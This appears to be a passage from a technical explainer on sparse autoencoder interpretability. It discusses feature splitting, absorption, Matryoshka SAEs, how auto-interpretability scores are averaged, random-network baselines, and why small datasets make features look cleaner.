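Of the three features, one fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that its strings decoded to ordinary text. The digit feature was useful for prediction because the tokeniser usually joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that the language model uses. But the original feature also responded to a single, broader concept, so the rarer features that replaced it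 are more specific but not necessarily more monosemantic.

Splitting went much further for common words. One of the larger SAEs had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts, such as "the" in physics. Bricken and colleagues give two possible reasons. One is that the L1 penalty pushes too far towards sparsity, since one feature for the combination has a lower penalty than separate features for "the" and physics. The other, which they believe is true to some extent, is that the model itself has a separate direction for the combination, because this lets it predict the next word more sharply than adding the predictions for "the" and for physics. If a particular feature exists only because of the penalty, it is rare and easy to explain but doesn't match a concept the model uses.

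### Feature absorption

Absorption makes a general feature fire less often by creating exceptions to it. Suppose a model represents "dog" and "golden retriever" as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and "golden retriever" occurs only with "dog". When the input is a golden retriever, an SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly in two ways.

| | Dog feature | Golden retriever feature | L0 | L1 |
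|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | fires with value 1 | fires with value 1 | 2 | 2 |
| With absorption | silent | fires with value 1.41, in a direction that combines both | 1 | 1.41 |

Absorption lowers L0 and L1 without changing the reconstruction, so all the usual sparsity limits favor it. It is also easy for the encoder to learn. If the dog feature's encoder row is the dog direction minus the retriever direction, the feature's activation is 1 for other dogs and 0 for golden retrievers.

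The dog feature now fires only on dogs other than golden retrievers, but a person or a language model reading its activations would probably label it "dogs". That label fits every passage on which the feature fires. It is wrong only for passages about golden retrievers, and a random sample of passages on which the feature does not fire will contain hardly any of those. A feature can therefore fire less often and have a good explanation even though it has become worse at detecting its concept.

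Matryoshka SAEs make absorption more costly by requiring small subsets of the features to reconstruct the activation on their own. With subsets of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_L, where the last is the whole SAE, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m features. Suppose the smallest subset contains the dog feature but not the golden retriever feature. With absorption, this subset reconstructs nothing on a golden retriever and has a squared error of 2. Without it, the dog feature fires and the error is 1. The full SAE has no error in either case, so the total loss now favours a dog feature that fires on all dogs.

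This doesn't remove the incentive to mix concepts. If 30% of dogs in the data are golden retrievers, adding about 0.18 units of the retriever direction to the dog feature lowers the total loss per dog from 0.3 to about 0.25. The small subset has no other way to represent retrievers, just as the SAE in the earlier example had no other way to represent A.

Matryoshka SAEs matched the true concepts best in SynthSAEBench, despite reconstructing the activations poorly. Their best average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained directly on the activations reached 0.97, so a much better score than the best SAE's was possible.

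### Averages that hide dense features

The usual way to summarise auto-interpretability scores is to average them with equal weight for every feature. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that this can hide a few dense, unclear features that do most of the work. They suggest also weighting each feature's score sᵢ by its firing rate pᵢ:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

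The denominator is the average L0. The result is the expected score of a feature picked at random from all the activations on a text, which is close to what someone sees when reading the active features token by token.

Their counterexample is an SAE with M features for activations with N dimensions, where M is much larger than N. N of the features reconstruct the activation completely, and the remaining M − N each detect one specific pair of neighbouring tokens. Suppose M is 16,384 and N is 512, which leaves 15,872 pair detectors. Each pair detector fires on one token in 10,000 and scores 0.9, while the other 512 features fire on every token and score 0.1. The unweighted average score is 0.875, which would make the SAE look excellent even though it explains almost nothing about the network. The average weighted by how often each feature fires is only about 0.10.

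The weighted average has the opposite weakness. In this example, the pair detectors make up 97% of the features but have only 0.3% of the weight. A researcher who trained an SAE to find rare diseases in clinical notes could lose all the features for those diseases without noticing a change in the weighted score. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages.

Interpretability scores fell as firing rate rose, at every level of sparsity. This supports the claim that rare features are easier to explain. It does not show that making a given feature fire less would make it easier to explain, because frequent and rare features differ in what they represent.

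Scores also depend on which passages the test includes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, scores were significantly lower when the test used only random passages than when it also included those with the strongest activations, though the SAE features still beat the baselines.

Random text is a hard test for rare features because even a low rate of false predictions can outnumber a feature's real firings. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000, and its explanation predicts every firing but also wrongly predicts one on one token in 1,000. The explanation is right almost every time in a sample where half the tokens activate the feature, but in ordinary text about 99% of the firings it predicts are wrong. Bricken and colleagues found that when they weighted their test passages to match ordinary text, many features' scores dropped close to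 zero, while neurons' scores changed less. An advantage for rare features may therefore depend partly on testing them on text chosen to activate them.

### High scores from random networks

Bricken and colleagues tested whether a high automated score shows that a feature reflects something the network learned. They shuffled the entries within each of a transformer's weight matrices, which kept the distribution of weights but destroyed their structure, and trained an SAE on the result. Its features had a higher median automated score than those from the real transformer.

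The reason was that many of the shuffled network's features responded to a single token. The researchers counted a feature as single-token if the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. The shuffled network had more of these features than the real transformer, and they were purer, often firing on the same token even in their weakest examples. A language model can explain such a feature in a few words and predict its activations almost perfectly. Among the other features, the real transformer's scored higher than the shuffled network's, which scored about as badly as neurons.

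The real features did better on two other tests. In one, people scored them higher, partly because the scale also covered a feature's effect on the model's predictions. In the other, a language model used each explanation to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely. Its median accuracy was 74% for the real features and 50%, or chance, for those from the shuffled network. Checking what a feature does, as well as when it fires, therefore helps to distinguish learned features from patterns in the text.

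Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 100 million tokens, using both trained models and several kinds of random ones. For each SAE, they scored 100 random features by asking a language model to tell correctly marked activating tokens from incorrectly marked ones. In the larger models, the trained and random networks scored about the same. (They describe the 2023 experiment as separating the two effectively, but its appendix reports the higher median for the shuffled network.)

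As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, and scores fell almost to chance. The random networks' high scores therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which a random network can pass on to later layers without learning anything.

They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. Features in the random models mostly responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. Preferring rare, easily explained features could therefore mean choosing those that reveal least about what the network has learned.

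### Why features look cleaner in small datasets

With little data, a feature can look monosemantic just because the dataset contains no counterexamples to its explanation. In a corpus of German text, a feature that fires on "die" would seem to represent a German article. Its second meaning, the English verb, would appear only when someone ran the SAE on English text.

The fewer times a feature fires, the less a check of its explanation can show. If a share q of the feature's firings don't fit the explanation, the chance that n independent firings all fit is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share of misfits that is still plausible when all n firings fit.

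| Firings checked, all fitting | Share of misfits still plausible | Tokens needed if the feature fires on one in 100,000 | Tokens needed if it fires on one in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 26% | 1 million | 100 |
| 100 | up to 3% | 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | up to 0.3% | 100 million | 10,000 |

The same dataset is therefore a far stricter test of a dense feature than of a rare one. In a million tokens, a rare feature with ten clean firings could still be responding to something else a quarter of the time, while a dense feature fires about 100,000 times, and each firing is a chance to find a mismatch. Repeated epochs add no new firings, and several firings from one document provide less evidence than the table's figures imply.

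A memorised feature is the extreme case, since any accurate description of its one training example explains it perfectly.

Having few examples of a concept can also cause the mixing that *Sparse but Wrong* describes, even between unrelated concepts. In the earlier calculation, B's feature includes A in proportion to the difference between how often A occurs with B and without B. If A and B are independent but B occurs only ten times, A's measured rate with B has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. B's feature would then typically contain about 0.15 units of A by chance, compared with less than 0.002 units after 80,000 occurrences. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test this calculation, since they trained on 15 million artificial samples and did not vary the number.

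Auto-interpretability scoring checks explanations of features on new passages, but in a small dataset these passages can come from the same few documents as the passages used to write the explanations. A stricter test would use documents from other sources, with enough text for rare features to fire many times.

Smith and colleagues' work on harmful requests shows how much a change of source can matter. One of their best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, and it separated the two sets because only the harmless set contained questions. Nothing in those sets contradicted the idea that the feature detected harmless requests.

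After they fixed such problems, classifiers that used about 20 SAE features were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind but clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds, where the linear probe was still nearly perfect. Training the probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations lowered its score by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had trained on large amounts of text, so these results concern a small set of labelled examples, not scarce SAE training data. Still, they show that features can seem to capture a concept on held-out examples from one source and then fail on examples from another.
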